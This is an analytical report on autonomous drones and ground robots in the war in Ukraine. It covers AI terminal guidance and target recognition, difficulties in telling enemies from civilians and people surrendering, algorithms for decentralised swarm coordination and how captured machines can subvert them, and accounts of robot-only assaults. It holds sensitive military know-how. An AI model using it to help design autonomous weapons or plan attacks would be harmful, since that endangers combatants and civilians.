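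Driving across a battlefield takes a huge amount of computing power, as RAND points out. An army can put the computers on the robot, which makes it more expensive, or keep them elsewhere and send the results over a link that can be jammed. Software also can't overcome the physical limits on where a vehicle can go. Infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that wheeled and tracked vehicles can't cross.

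The systems Ukraine has fielded are correspondingly limited. The Lava regiment's self-driving robot relied on a laser scan of its route, which goes out of date when a shell hits the track or someone lays a mine there. Making the scan also requires prior access to the route, which an army seldom has when it wants to take new ground. The Third Army Corps has avoided part of the problem by using heavy bomber drones to carry some robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions.

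### Following a target that a person has chosen

Armies have made the most progress in automating the final approach of an air attack. The operator marks a target in the video and the software stores its appearance. In each new frame, the software finds the best match, measures its distance from the centre of the image and steers the drone to reduce that distance. It repeats this many times a second, so it can correct small errors before impact.

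The Fourth Law sells this function as a module called TFL-1. In 2025 it guided an FPV drone through the last 500 metres of flight and added 10 to 20 percent to the drone's cost, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). DroneXL (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's guidance could lock on to targets from up to 1,000 metres away, including vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour, and finish the attack after losing contact completely. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies 1,000 metres in 36 seconds, and that short period of autonomy is enough to carry it past jammers near the target and below the radio horizon.

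The published success rates are encouraging but based on little data. In one Ukrainian trial, the first ten launches all hit, according to a *Le Monde* report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. A module with a true hit rate of about 75 percent could plausibly do the same, and the trial doesn't show how well the module would work against smoke or decoys.

The company's figures suggest two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money, but Defence Matters notes that no independent test data have appeared. A fourfold improvement is possible only if pilots previously hit with a quarter of their drones or fewer, so that figure probably reflects heavy jamming or poor pilots. Even a twofold improvement would cut the cost of each hit by 45 percent, which explains manufacturers' interest. In April 2026 another FPV drone with TFL-1 received the official approval that makes large-scale procurement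 possible, according to *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026).

Russia already mass-produces the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood attack drone that initially cost about $300. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that every mass-produced model now comes with basic AI functions. Its guidance follows an object that moves and stands out from the background, without identifying it. This takes little computing power, but it suggests the drone could lose its target behind a tree and follow something else that stands out.

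Videos of strikes are poor evidence of this kind of autonomy. The manufacturer of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, which seemed to suggest advanced guidance. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

Estimates of how many drones have such software also vary. The American company Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that can lock on to targets, according to The Straits Times. QOSHE estimates that thousands of drones have AI-assisted targeting, among millions that people control remotely. QOSHE's figure may be lower because it describes drones that can find targets as well as lock on to them.

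Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last 20 seconds, the drone will continue. The operator takes that risk when locking on, and the risk grows as the software becomes able to take over farther from the target.

### Recognising targets

Finding a target without human help is harder, because the software has no marked object to compare with each new image. It must search the whole scene for anything that resembles its training examples.

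The V2U appears to do this in combat. It carries an Nvidia processor and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that detects objects in images. Bondar reports that the drone can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity and select targets by itself. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator. There was therefore no control signal to jam, and no operator could have recalled the drones.

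The best-known incident is weaker evidence of autonomy than the missing modem. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar interprets this as autonomous target selection. However, the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems, and Ukrainian intelligence said a pilot could fly the drone through that connection. An operator may therefore have directed the May attack. If the software did choose the target, the attack suggests it could find a crowd, but provides little evidence that it could tell soldiers from civilians within one.

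Nobody has published reliable hit or error rates for target recognition in this war. The Russian military rates its computer vision at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Level 6 generally means a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and level 9 means a system proven in use. The Fourth Law has a commercial reason to sound confident, but it still lists target detection and identification among the problems it has yet to solve.

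Recognition software also goes out of date as crews add cages, nets and new paint to their vehicles and the landscape changes with the seasons. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has built a system called Mushtra-E that retrains the software on images from the user's own drones. It has versions for airbases, field units and air force headquarters, which can be linked in a hierarchy. A drone that needs no link in flight may therefore still depend on a chain of people and computers to collect images and update its software between flights. Field units could do some of this themselves, but each would have fewer images to train on.

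### Friends, enemies and people who surrender

Steering software can measure its error as the distance between the target and the centre of the image, but there is no comparable measure for whether a soldier is an enemy. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed vehicles, similar drones and civilian pickup trucks, and mud can hide a uniform or an armband. The deciding fact, such as which headquarters sent a truck, may not be visible.

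Even accurate software can make many mistakes when enemies are rare. Suppose 10 of the 100 people in an area are enemy fighters, and a program correctly flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average it would flag 9.5 fighters and 4.5 other people, so nearly a third of the people it flagged would not be fighters. Friendly soldiers could carry radio tags to identify themselves, but an enemy might jam, copy or track the tags, and civilians would not have them.

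Companies that sell autonomy are also cautious about this. Alex Fink, US chief executive of the drone-software company Swarmer, told AFP that technology could not yet be trusted to decide "what's a valid target", according to The Standard. In Swarmer's systems, people either fly the final attack or select the targets.

One way around the problem is to restrict where a machine may attack. QOSHE gives the example of a commander who lets drones strike armoured vehicles inside a defined corridor but requires human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. This works best in a strip of ground that neither friendly troops nor civilians enter, and badly in an ordinary assault, where the two sides soon mix. An all-robot assault would have an advantage because no friendly soldiers would be present, although civilians might be.

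It would not remove the problem of surrender. A soldier who gives up looks almost the same as a moment earlier, with the same uniform and perhaps a rifle still within reach. The software would have to infer the soldier's change of intention from raised hands, a white cloth or a refusal to move. A wounded soldier may be unable to make these signs, and another soldier may fake them. The software would also have far fewer training pictures of people surrendering to drones than of tanks.

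To accept a surrender, someone has to hold fire, show the soldier where to go and watch in case he changes his mind. When two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian machines in the summer of 2025, pilots watching through the cameras could do all this. A machine that had lost its link would have to do it alone, and the law protects people who surrender whether or not the link is working.

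## Coordinating many machines without a central controller

Machines that navigate independently can still collide or deliver the same load twice. A central computer could prevent this by tracking every machine and giving it orders, but the whole group would then depend on that computer and the links to it. Under decentralised control, each machine decides what to do using its own data and messages from its neighbours, so the group can lose any one machine and keep working.

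### Flocking

The best-known rules for this came from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. Every simulated bird followed three rules, in decreasing order of priority:

1. Avoid colliding with nearby birds.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them.

The second rule prevents most collisions before the first is needed, because birds flying at the same velocity don't get closer together. No bird leads, and none has information about the flock as a whole.

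Reynolds's program compared every bird with every other, so ten times as many birds meant a hundred times as much work. Real flocks and schools don't seem to have this problem. Herring can migrate in schools of millions, presumably because each fish responds to only a few others.

Drone software uses rules similar to those the fish follow. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) kept versions of the first two rules and replaced the third with one that steers each drone towards its own destination. Each drone responds only to others nearby, so adding drones elsewhere doesn't increase the computation it has to do. The method handled 5,000 drones in simulation.

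Flocking rules tell machines how to move near one another. They don't settle a common plan or decide who does which job.

### Agreeing on a number

Suppose three supply robots must travel at the same speed, and their software initially proposes 3, 6 and 9 kilometres an hour. They can agree without sending the proposals to a central computer if each repeatedly moves its own value towards its neighbours' values:

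new value = old value + *ε* × (sum of each neighbour's value minus the old value)

This is the consensus update, where *ε* is a small fixed step. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) shows that in a connected network with two-way links, every machine's value converges on the average of the starting values.

If *ε* is one third and the robots are in a line, so that only the middle one can reach both others, their speeds go from 3, 6 and 9 to 4, 6 and 8 after one round, and to about 4.7, 6 and 7.3 after two. Each round removes a third of the remaining disagreement. If the two outer robots can also reach each other, all three speeds become 6 after one round.

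The difference comes from the network's algebraic connectivity. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that has each machine's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two machines share a link, and 0 elsewhere. It is 1 for the line of three robots and 3 for the triangle. A network with fewer links generally has a lower value, and its machines take longer to agree because information has to pass through more of them. In a long line, doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed to agree.

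When the network splits, the value drops to zero and the robots can no longer all agree. If the third robot goes out of range at the start, the other two settle on 4.5 kilometres an hour while the third continues at 9, and the convoy breaks up.

### Sharing out jobs by auction

Robots can also divide up a list of jobs by exchanging messages. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents a widely used method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. The algorithm repeats two steps until nothing changes.

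First, each robot builds a bundle of jobs. It adds whichever job would increase its score most, bids that increase, and repeats this until the bundle is full or it can't beat the highest bids it knows of. Second, neighbouring robots exchange lists of the highest bids and who made them. A robot that has been outbid on a job gives up that job and every job it added later, because it calculated the later bids assuming it would do the earlier job.

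Suppose robots A, B and C are in radio contact and have four loads to deliver to different positions. Each robot has a score for each load, based on how quickly it could reach that load's position. A robot can take two loads, but the second scores 2 points less because it arrives later.

| Robot | Water | Food | Batteries | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
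| C | 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

In the first round, A bids 9 for water and 6 for food. B bids 10 for water and 5 for batteries, and C bids 8 for medicine and 5 for food. After the exchange, A gives up water because B bid more, and gives up food along with it. C gives up food because A's bid of 6 was higher than its 5.

In the second round, A bids for food again. Food is now its first delivery, so it bids the full 8. No robot can beat a standing bid, so the auction ends. A gets food, B gets water and batteries, and C gets medicine. The total is 31 points, the highest possible.

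Suppose B breaks down before loading anything. The robots need an extra rule for this, such as treating a robot as lost after a minute without messages. A and C then cancel B's bids and hold another auction. A adds water for 7 points and C adds batteries for 4, so every load still has a carrier, though the total falls to 27.

If B had broken down on the road, somebody would also have to replace the loads on board. If B's radio alone had failed, B would keep going and two robots would deliver water to the same place. A second delivery of water would only be wasteful, but the mistake would matter more with the last of the medicine.

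Choi and colleagues proved that the algorithm settles on an allocation with no duplicated jobs and at least half the best possible score. A central planner would reach the same allocation by repeatedly picking the robot and job that added most to the total score. The number of rounds is at most the number of jobs multiplied by the number of radio hops between the two farthest robots, which is four in this example. For 100 jobs and a line of 50 robots, the limit is 4,900 rounds.

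The proof assumes that taking on one job never makes another more valuable. Delivering a radio and delivering its batteries would break this assumption if each is useless without the other. The network also has to stay connected while the auction runs. Robots with different information about the road can still agree on who goes, but the guarantee of half the best score no longer holds, because some of their bids are wrong.

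### Mesh networks and their traffic

In a mesh network, messages can usually take another route if one relay is lost. The drawback is the amount of radio traffic. If each machine sends one message and every machine in the group transmits it once, 10 machines make 100 transmissions and 100 machines make 10,000.

Balázs and colleagues avoided this by not relaying messages. Each of their drones broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second, in messages of under 100 bytes. A drone that received every message from 100 others would take in only about 100 kilobytes a second, which ordinary Wi-Fi can manage. Reception usually began to worsen beyond 80 metres, which helped because each drone mostly received messages from the drones it might hit.

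Short-range radio works well for avoiding collisions, but it is less suitable for ground robots spread over several kilometres. These robots need either relays or stronger transmitters, and stronger transmitters interfere with more of the group. Live video would also use far more radio capacity than short status messages.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes a flight test in which each drone calculated a box containing every place it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcast the box to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones braked. When the team ordered all the drones to the same point at the same height, the drones stopped without colliding. The method relies on a network to carry the broadcasts, and even eight drones can strain a cheap one.

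But on average only about 60 percent of the expected messages arrived. If the losses were independent, a drone would miss three messages in a row from a given neighbour about 6 percent of the time. In the second phase of the tests, some messages took up to 2.8 seconds to arrive. A drone flying at its top speed of 10 metres per second would travel 28 metres in that time. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the onboard computers could have handled 3,968 drones, but expected the radio network to fail long before that.

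Delays also force drones to fly farther apart. Balázs and colleagues calculated that two drones approaching head-on at 8 metres per second need 26.6 metres to stop if both react a second late, and that the late reaction accounts for 16 of those metres.

### False messages from captured machines

An enemy that captures a robot may obtain its encryption keys, and the robot's messages will then look genuine. If the enemy makes the third robot in the convoy example broadcast a speed of 0 and ignore the replies, the other two will slow until they have practically stopped. As Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out, a single machine that never changes its value eventually brings all the others to that value. Two such machines with different values prevent any agreement.

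An auction is just as easy to sabotage. A captured robot could bid 10 for the medicine and never deliver it, while the others treated the job as taken.

Honest robots can ignore the most extreme values they receive, or reopen a job if the recipient doesn't confirm delivery. These defences need enough honest neighbours and working links. A classic result in computer science is that, without unforgeable signatures, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members send false messages, so a group of three can't tolerate even one. Robots can use signatures to check who sent a message, but not whether the sender's bid was honest.

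A central controller can stay far behind the front, where it is harder to capture, but a decentralised ground force would have to leave its machines, and the cryptographic keys inside them, within the enemy's reach.

### Field experiments

In 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. The drones used depth cameras and onboard computers to avoid the trees and one another, without GPS or any other outside infrastructure. Enrica Soria, a roboticist who was not involved, told AFP that no swarm had successfully flown in such an unstructured outdoor setting before, according to ScienceAlert.

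Balázs and colleagues flew a much larger group, but in open air. Their 100 drones crossed a circle 250 metres wide, each heading for a series of random points, and none collided. Their average progress was 3.57 metres per second, below their cruising speed of 6, partly because they had to go around or wait for one another. Some pairs came dangerously close, and the team advised anyone repeating the flight to leave more space.

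The drones also needed GPS, and a ground station sent corrections to make their position readings more accurate. They could have flown without the corrections by staying farther apart, but they had no substitute for GPS.

More recent experiments without outside positioning have been small. *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) describes how four drones with laser scanners followed another drone through dense forest at up to 3 metres per second without colliding or losing sight of it. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) also reports outdoor flights by four drones that used laser scanners to find their positions and did their computing on board.

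Other drone groups called swarms still rely on a central computer. For *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026), researchers in Toulouse flew five commercial drones with a method designed for decentralised communication, but hardware limits forced them to do all the calculations on a ground station. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports flights near Bordeaux in gusts of up to 33 kilometres an hour, some with an intruder drone that flew towards the centre of the group. The control software took the drones' positions from a ground station and sent back their next destinations. Both experiments test rules for moving as a group, but neither shows that the group could keep operating without its ground station.

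Swarm methods are rarely tested outdoors. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on new methods for controlling swarms, checking them or assigning them tasks. Only 8 percent included outdoor experiments, and 1 percent involved more than three drones.

The forest flight is therefore good evidence that ten drones can coordinate without infrastructure, and the 100-drone flight shows that larger groups can coordinate with GPS. Neither group faced jamming or gunfire. The experiments also provide little evidence about ground robots, which can't change height to let one another pass.

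### What armies use

Much of what journalists call a swarm is a salvo. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) illustrates the difference with Russia's raids by Shahed long-range attack drones. Hundreds may fly at once, but people plan the raid before launch, and each drone generally follows its assigned route. There is no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets after losses. Some decoys may relay messages for the others, which would make the raid a networked salvo but not necessarily a swarm.

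Russia's V2U attack drones come closer to a swarm, and they can coordinate without radio. Each has wings of a different colour, according to The Straits Times. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the second most important. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the red one's target. Much like Reynolds's birds, each drone acts on what it can see of the others.

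The method suits the V2Us with no modem that Ukraine recovered, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the order too early, and the drones behind it will follow. People presumably set the order and the search area before launch, while the drones choose their targets and decide when to take over from one another.

Pasika leaves more decisions to people. Its FPV drones communicate by radio as they circle, but the operator chooses the targets. A National Guard operator told the newspaper that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. This is useful first-hand testimony, but it doesn't show how much the communication between drones contributed, because having several drones already overhead would help even if they exchanged no messages.

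Swarmer has taken coordination further. In its first reported success, in September 2025, one operator controlled a scout and two bombers, using the scout to find a target that the bombers then attacked automatically. The company says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Militarnyi reports that with Swarmer's Styx software, the operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones can divide up the scouting and striking, adjust their routes and respond to losses.

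This is decentralised in that another drone can take over a lost drone's role, but the operator is still a single point of failure for anything that needs a new human decision. Swarmer's Alex Fink told AFP that the company had been deploying early versions in combat since April 2024, according to The Standard. But the deployments have remained small, and Militarnyi reports that neither Ukraine nor Russia has used coordinated autonomous swarms on a large scale.

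Ukraine now also uses group control for cargo. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which drones take off one after another and fly without GPS to an area the operator has marked on a map. The software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The operator sees all the drones on one interface, can switch between them with a click, and flies each one by hand only in the final minutes.

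The ministry reports that the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. It gives no figures for drones, crews or weather, so some of the increase may have other causes. The manual flying in the final minutes of each delivery also limits how far the system can grow. If it takes three minutes, one operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are waiting. One system plans the routes for the whole group, so this looks more like efficient central control than a swarm.

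The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested a larger group in its OFFSET programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report that one commander ran missions with 100 robots of different types at Army urban training sites. According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and could make small adjustments to it. The commander didn't drive the individual vehicles.

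A newer US programme, Swarm Forge, is closer to a weapon an army might buy. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a promotional video of several FPV drones using Auterion's Nemyx software to hit targets in quick succession, though such a video can't show how often these attacks fail. The Straits Times reports that the operator selects a target and the software carries out the rest of the attack. The drones attack in order of priority, and if one is lost, another takes over its target.

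Larger demonstrations have revealed even less about how drones coordinate. A US Air Force video from 2017 shows about 100 miniature aircraft flying together to a point and circling there. Balázs and colleagues declined to treat it as a scientific result because it gives no details of how the aircraft coordinated. Chinese state media reported in the same year that the state-owned electronics company CETC had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones together, but this too reveals little about what the drones decided for themselves. Zhou's forest flight is better evidence of Chinese ability, although it was university research, not a military programme.

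### How many people each machine needs

A small drone that doesn't follow a pre-programmed path can need up to six people to control and maintain it. Swarmer's first reported team had one operator for three drones, and OFFSET had one commander for 100 robots. These ratios are not comparable, because the six include maintenance staff and the other figures count only the person in control.

If three drones each have a crew of six, including one pilot, having one pilot fly all three reduces the total from 18 people to 16. Any larger reduction has to come from the people who charge, arm, launch and repair the drones, and better coordination in flight doesn't reduce their work. Software that divides a pilot's time among several drones could still be valuable if trained pilots are the scarcest members of the crew.

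OFFSET also suggests a limit to how much one commander can supervise. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from five components and found that it often exceeded the overload threshold. The commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions, so exceeding the threshold did not necessarily mean failure. But the training site was not under fire, and a commander in battle would have more decisions to make.

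Ground robots are likely to need more attention than aircraft. In earlier experiments, a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and performance often fell as a result. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that those robots had to deal with kerbs and other barriers that aircraft often avoid. If a robot in a convoy of 20 gets stuck every few minutes, the convoy's supervisor will spend most of the day freeing robots.

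### Are swarms overrated?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, thinks swarms are "totally overhyped" because they make a good science-fiction story. Azhnyuk sees swarming as only one of many features of autonomy, alongside navigation, choosing targets and carrying out attacks. The Fourth Law sells other kinds of autonomy, so this view is partly a judgement on competitors. But it fits the evidence from the front, where guidance for single drones is already in mass production and swarms are still small.

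Simple planning can also achieve much of what people want from a swarm. Suppose ten cargo drones each choose one of ten positions at random. On average they will reach only 6.5 different positions, because some will choose the same one. Assigning each drone a different position before take-off raises the figure to ten without any communication between drones. Communication in flight becomes useful when the plan goes wrong, for example when a drone crashes or a position moves.

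Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 shows how much planning can achieve in a military operation. Ukraine launched 117 FPV drones from deep inside Russia against air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Militarnyi attributes the result to 18 months of preparation and notes that the drones did not act as a swarm. Such a plan works best against stationary targets. It would help robots guarding a position less, because the enemy decides when and where to attack.

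Some reports of large swarms are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, which allowed Ukrainian troops to advance rapidly. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. Several hundred separately piloted drones could have had the same effect, and the commentators, who were on the side under attack, may not have known how the drones were controlled.

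Officials are more hopeful than Azhnyuk, but they don't claim to have large swarms yet. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AFP that drone swarms were in the testing phase. Andrii Lebedenko, Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief, said existing projects were small but growing, and mass deployment was possible in the coming years. In early 2026 some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because mesh networks are hard to enlarge.

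## Taking ground: robot assaults in Ukraine from 2024 to 2026

Ukrainian units have attacked Russian positions with ground robots since 2024, although swarm technology is still immature. People steer the robots and coordinate them by watching shared video. Most accounts of these attacks come from the units that carried them out, and most of the others come from the Russian side, so the source of each account matters.

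### Lyptsi, December 2024

The Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard made the first widely reported attack using only ground and FPV drones near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. A brigade spokesman announced the attack on 20 December 2024 and said it involved "dozens" of machines, but did not say when it took place, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*.

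The most detailed account is The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with the unit's officers. One officer put the force at about 30 drones. It included ground robots carrying explosives or machine guns, FPV drones, one of which carried an assault rifle, and large multi-rotor aircraft that dropped munitions. Each machine had its own pilot. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, or up to three people per machine.

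The brigade rehearsed the attack three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours beforehand. The attack took an hour or two. The Russians were used to drones in the air but did not expect robots on the ground. The Ukrainians intercepted radio messages that suggested panic. Russian FPV drones tried to hit the robots and failed. Infantry moved in immediately afterwards and secured the position, which Ukraine still held two months later.

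A US Army study, *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), gives somewhat different figures. It counts more than 50 machines, perhaps because it includes more of the scouts. It also reports two losses to mud, whereas The Counteroffensive describes one robot that got stuck, which the unit later recovered. Boyer takes the absence of losses to Russian fire as a sign that Ukraine had suppressed the Russian defences, but surprise or luck would explain it equally well.

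Boyer's study relies on press reports based largely on the brigade's account, so it does not independently confirm that account. Reuters could not verify the brigade's claim to have made the first documented machine-only ground assault of the war (*Ukrainian brigade pioneers remote-controlled ground assaults*, 2025). The brigade's spokesman told Reuters that the enemy catches up with any advantage within weeks or, at most, a few months. If so, the surprise at Lyptsi is poor evidence of how well a similar attack would work today.

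### The surrender in summer 2025

On 9 July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position in Kharkiv region and the soldiers in it. Its ground-robot unit, NC13, first hit the fortifications with FPV drones and explosive robots. The surviving Russians surrendered as another robot approached the wrecked dugout, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines, according to Espreso's *3rd Assault Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots*.

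The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) adds that neighbouring units had already attacked the position twice and failed. This makes the robots look better than infantry, but the earlier assaults may have worn the defenders down. Although the operation was described as "without infantry", Ukrainian troops secured the fortifications and the nearby treeline afterwards.

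In April 2026 NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Kottasová and colleagues that the unit had taken the position "without a single shot being fired". That can only be true of gunfire, because the brigade itself described explosions and survivors. The Russians surrendered after one bombardment and in fear of another, rather than at the mere sight of a robot.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that three other Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. It also cites a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that unmanned systems had led more than 100 Russians to surrender that winter. His figure covers all types of unmanned system, and a soldier who surrenders to a drone in the open has not necessarily given up a position.

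### President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026

On 13 April 2026 President Zelensky said that, for the first time in the war, Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. He said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had suffered no losses, but did not say where or when this happened or which unit was involved. Some coverage, including RAND's, treated the capture as a new event.

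Zelensky was probably referring to the surrender of summer 2025. Both his account and the 3rd Assault Brigade's describe a position taken and Russians surrendering, and the brigade had announced its success in almost the same words, "without infantry and without losses". Fakti.bg's *More, faster, more deadly! Ukrainian combat robots are already retaking territory* (2026) also links his claim to the brigade's operation in Kharkiv region. The official website of the President of Ukraine places the claim in a list of Ukrainian-made weapons, some of them in use since 2023, so he could plausibly have included an older success.

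404 Media suggested that Zelensky meant Khartiia's attack near Lyptsi instead, but that fits less well because accounts of the attack do not mention prisoners. He could also have meant the January surrender near Lyman, but the Lowy Institute does not report that Ukraine took a position there.

Whichever event the 2026 announcement described, it was probably small. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told The Moscow Times that the target was likely a secondary position (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). A count of robot captures should include both the 2025 surrender and the 2026 announcement only if further details show that they were separate events.

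### Attacks in spring and summer 2026

Attacks using a few robots became more common in 2026. In May, Ukraine's 100th Mechanised Brigade used three against a Russian shelter. One drew the defenders' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026). UNITED24 Media (2026) reported that Khartiia's Lava unit had published footage of unmanned systems clearing a position near Kupiansk.

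A July attack north of Dobropillia, in Donetsk region, is better known. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that operators killed all five using three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns.

The operators belonged to Ukraine's 33rd assault regiment, which made the attack public. Their robot, the Droid TW 12.7, has a top speed of 7 kilometres an hour and a gun with a range of about a kilometre. A person controls it from cover through Starlink, a mobile network or a mesh network, and software helps aim the gun, according to razomua.media.

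The attack succeeded, but it was easier than an assault on the Russian front line. The five soldiers were isolated on ground that Ukraine otherwise controlled, so the robots did not have to cross a defended front to reach them. Noone does not say whether Ukrainian soldiers searched or occupied the buildings afterwards.

### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi was a counter-offensive by the Third Army Corps and attached units in the Lyman area of northern Donetsk region. The corps made it public in mid-September 2026 and announced its end on 14 October. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) dates its start to March, but Censor.NET's *Third Army Corps completes Operation "Vivaldi"* reports that the corps kept it secret for four months, which suggests a start in May. The earlier date may include preparations.

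The Third Corps could not simply mass troops and armour for a breakthrough. In July, Ukrainian forces had spotted a Russian force 70 to 120 kilometres from the front as it gathered to attack another corps, and reportedly destroyed more than 60 vehicles before it arrived. Eunews' *The drone battlefield is reshaping combined arms* (2026) uses this example to explain why the Third Corps focused first on the enemy's ability to see.

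It first stabilised its front and hunted down small groups of Russian infiltrators. Drones then struck supply routes and command posts dozens of miles behind the Russian line, while air-defence units shot down reconnaissance drones and Ukrainian pilots hunted Russian pilots. An opening attack drew Russian reserves to one part of the front while other units prepared the main assault elsewhere. Robots then advanced, followed by infantry.

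### How much ground Vivaldi regained

Andriy Biletskyi, who led the corps in the earlier phases and commanded the Centre Grouping of Forces by the end, said the operation regained 277 square kilometres. That is about 0.16 percent of the 177,000 square kilometres of Ukraine that Russia occupies. Reuters journalists interviewed six participants for The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*. They could not verify the participants' accounts of the fighting, but noted that independent analysts who map the front had recorded the gains. Vivaldi's result is therefore much better supported than that of any single robot assault.

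The figure is less certain. After two phases, the corps claimed 125 square kilometres but had retaken only 50 of them from Russian occupation, according to UNN's *Operation "Vivaldi"*. It had presumably cleared the other 75 of infiltrators. A third phase added 51 square kilometres, for a total of 176, according to Censor.NET's *Operation ’Vivaldi’*. Biletskyi later said that the final 277 excluded ground cleared of infiltrators. But if that figure continues the running total, it includes those 75 square kilometres, and the area retaken from occupation is closer to 200.

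Measuring the operation by area, even at 277 square kilometres, understates its military value. The operation also stopped a Russian attempt to get around Sloviansk from the north and shortened the Ukrainian line. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that it was an operationally significant defeat for Russia, although its effect was local.

### What the robots did in Vivaldi

Some robots attacked directly. NC13 used vehicles that each carried two Bullspike grenade launchers. The vehicles fired at Russian positions, then drove into the fortifications and exploded. The corps used BTR-60s, Soviet armoured personnel carriers that it had converted into remotely operated bombs, against the strongest fortifications. Fakti.bg reports that operators controlled robots from tens of kilometres behind the front, much farther than the distance of about 2 kilometres that Khartiia's crews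 had described in early 2025.

Heavy bomber drones carried other robots, loaded with explosives, more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. The corps called this a world first in Censor.NET's *For first time, Ukrainian forces have conducted ground assault behind enemy lines*. According to Ryan, the aim was partly to attack Russian drones and their control centres. It is unclear how often this happened. Axe writes of air assaults in the plural, but Reuters confirms only "at least one instance".

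Delivering a robot by drone spares it the most dangerous part of its journey but limits its size. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) describes a drone delivering an Ark-1 with an anti-tank mine in August. A fully loaded Ark-1 weighs 27 kilograms, about a tenth as much as an empty TerMIT, so it has little room for armour, ammunition or spare batteries. Such a robot can blow up a dugout but is poorly suited to staying there afterwards.

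Robots also cleared 30 kilometres of routes through minefields in the Shandryholove sector in two nights. The 3rd Army Corps said this would have taken two companies of engineers a week. Robots were removing about 60 percent of the anti-personnel mines in the corps's area, according to Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*.

The clearing rate is plausible. The Modern War Institute reports that the Zmiy, a Ukrainian mine-clearing robot that costs about $20,000, can clear 7,000 square metres a day. If the routes were 2 metres wide, five Zmiys could have cleared them in two days. Mine clearing may be the robots' most useful contribution to taking ground, because infantry need cleared paths whether soldiers or robots do the fighting.

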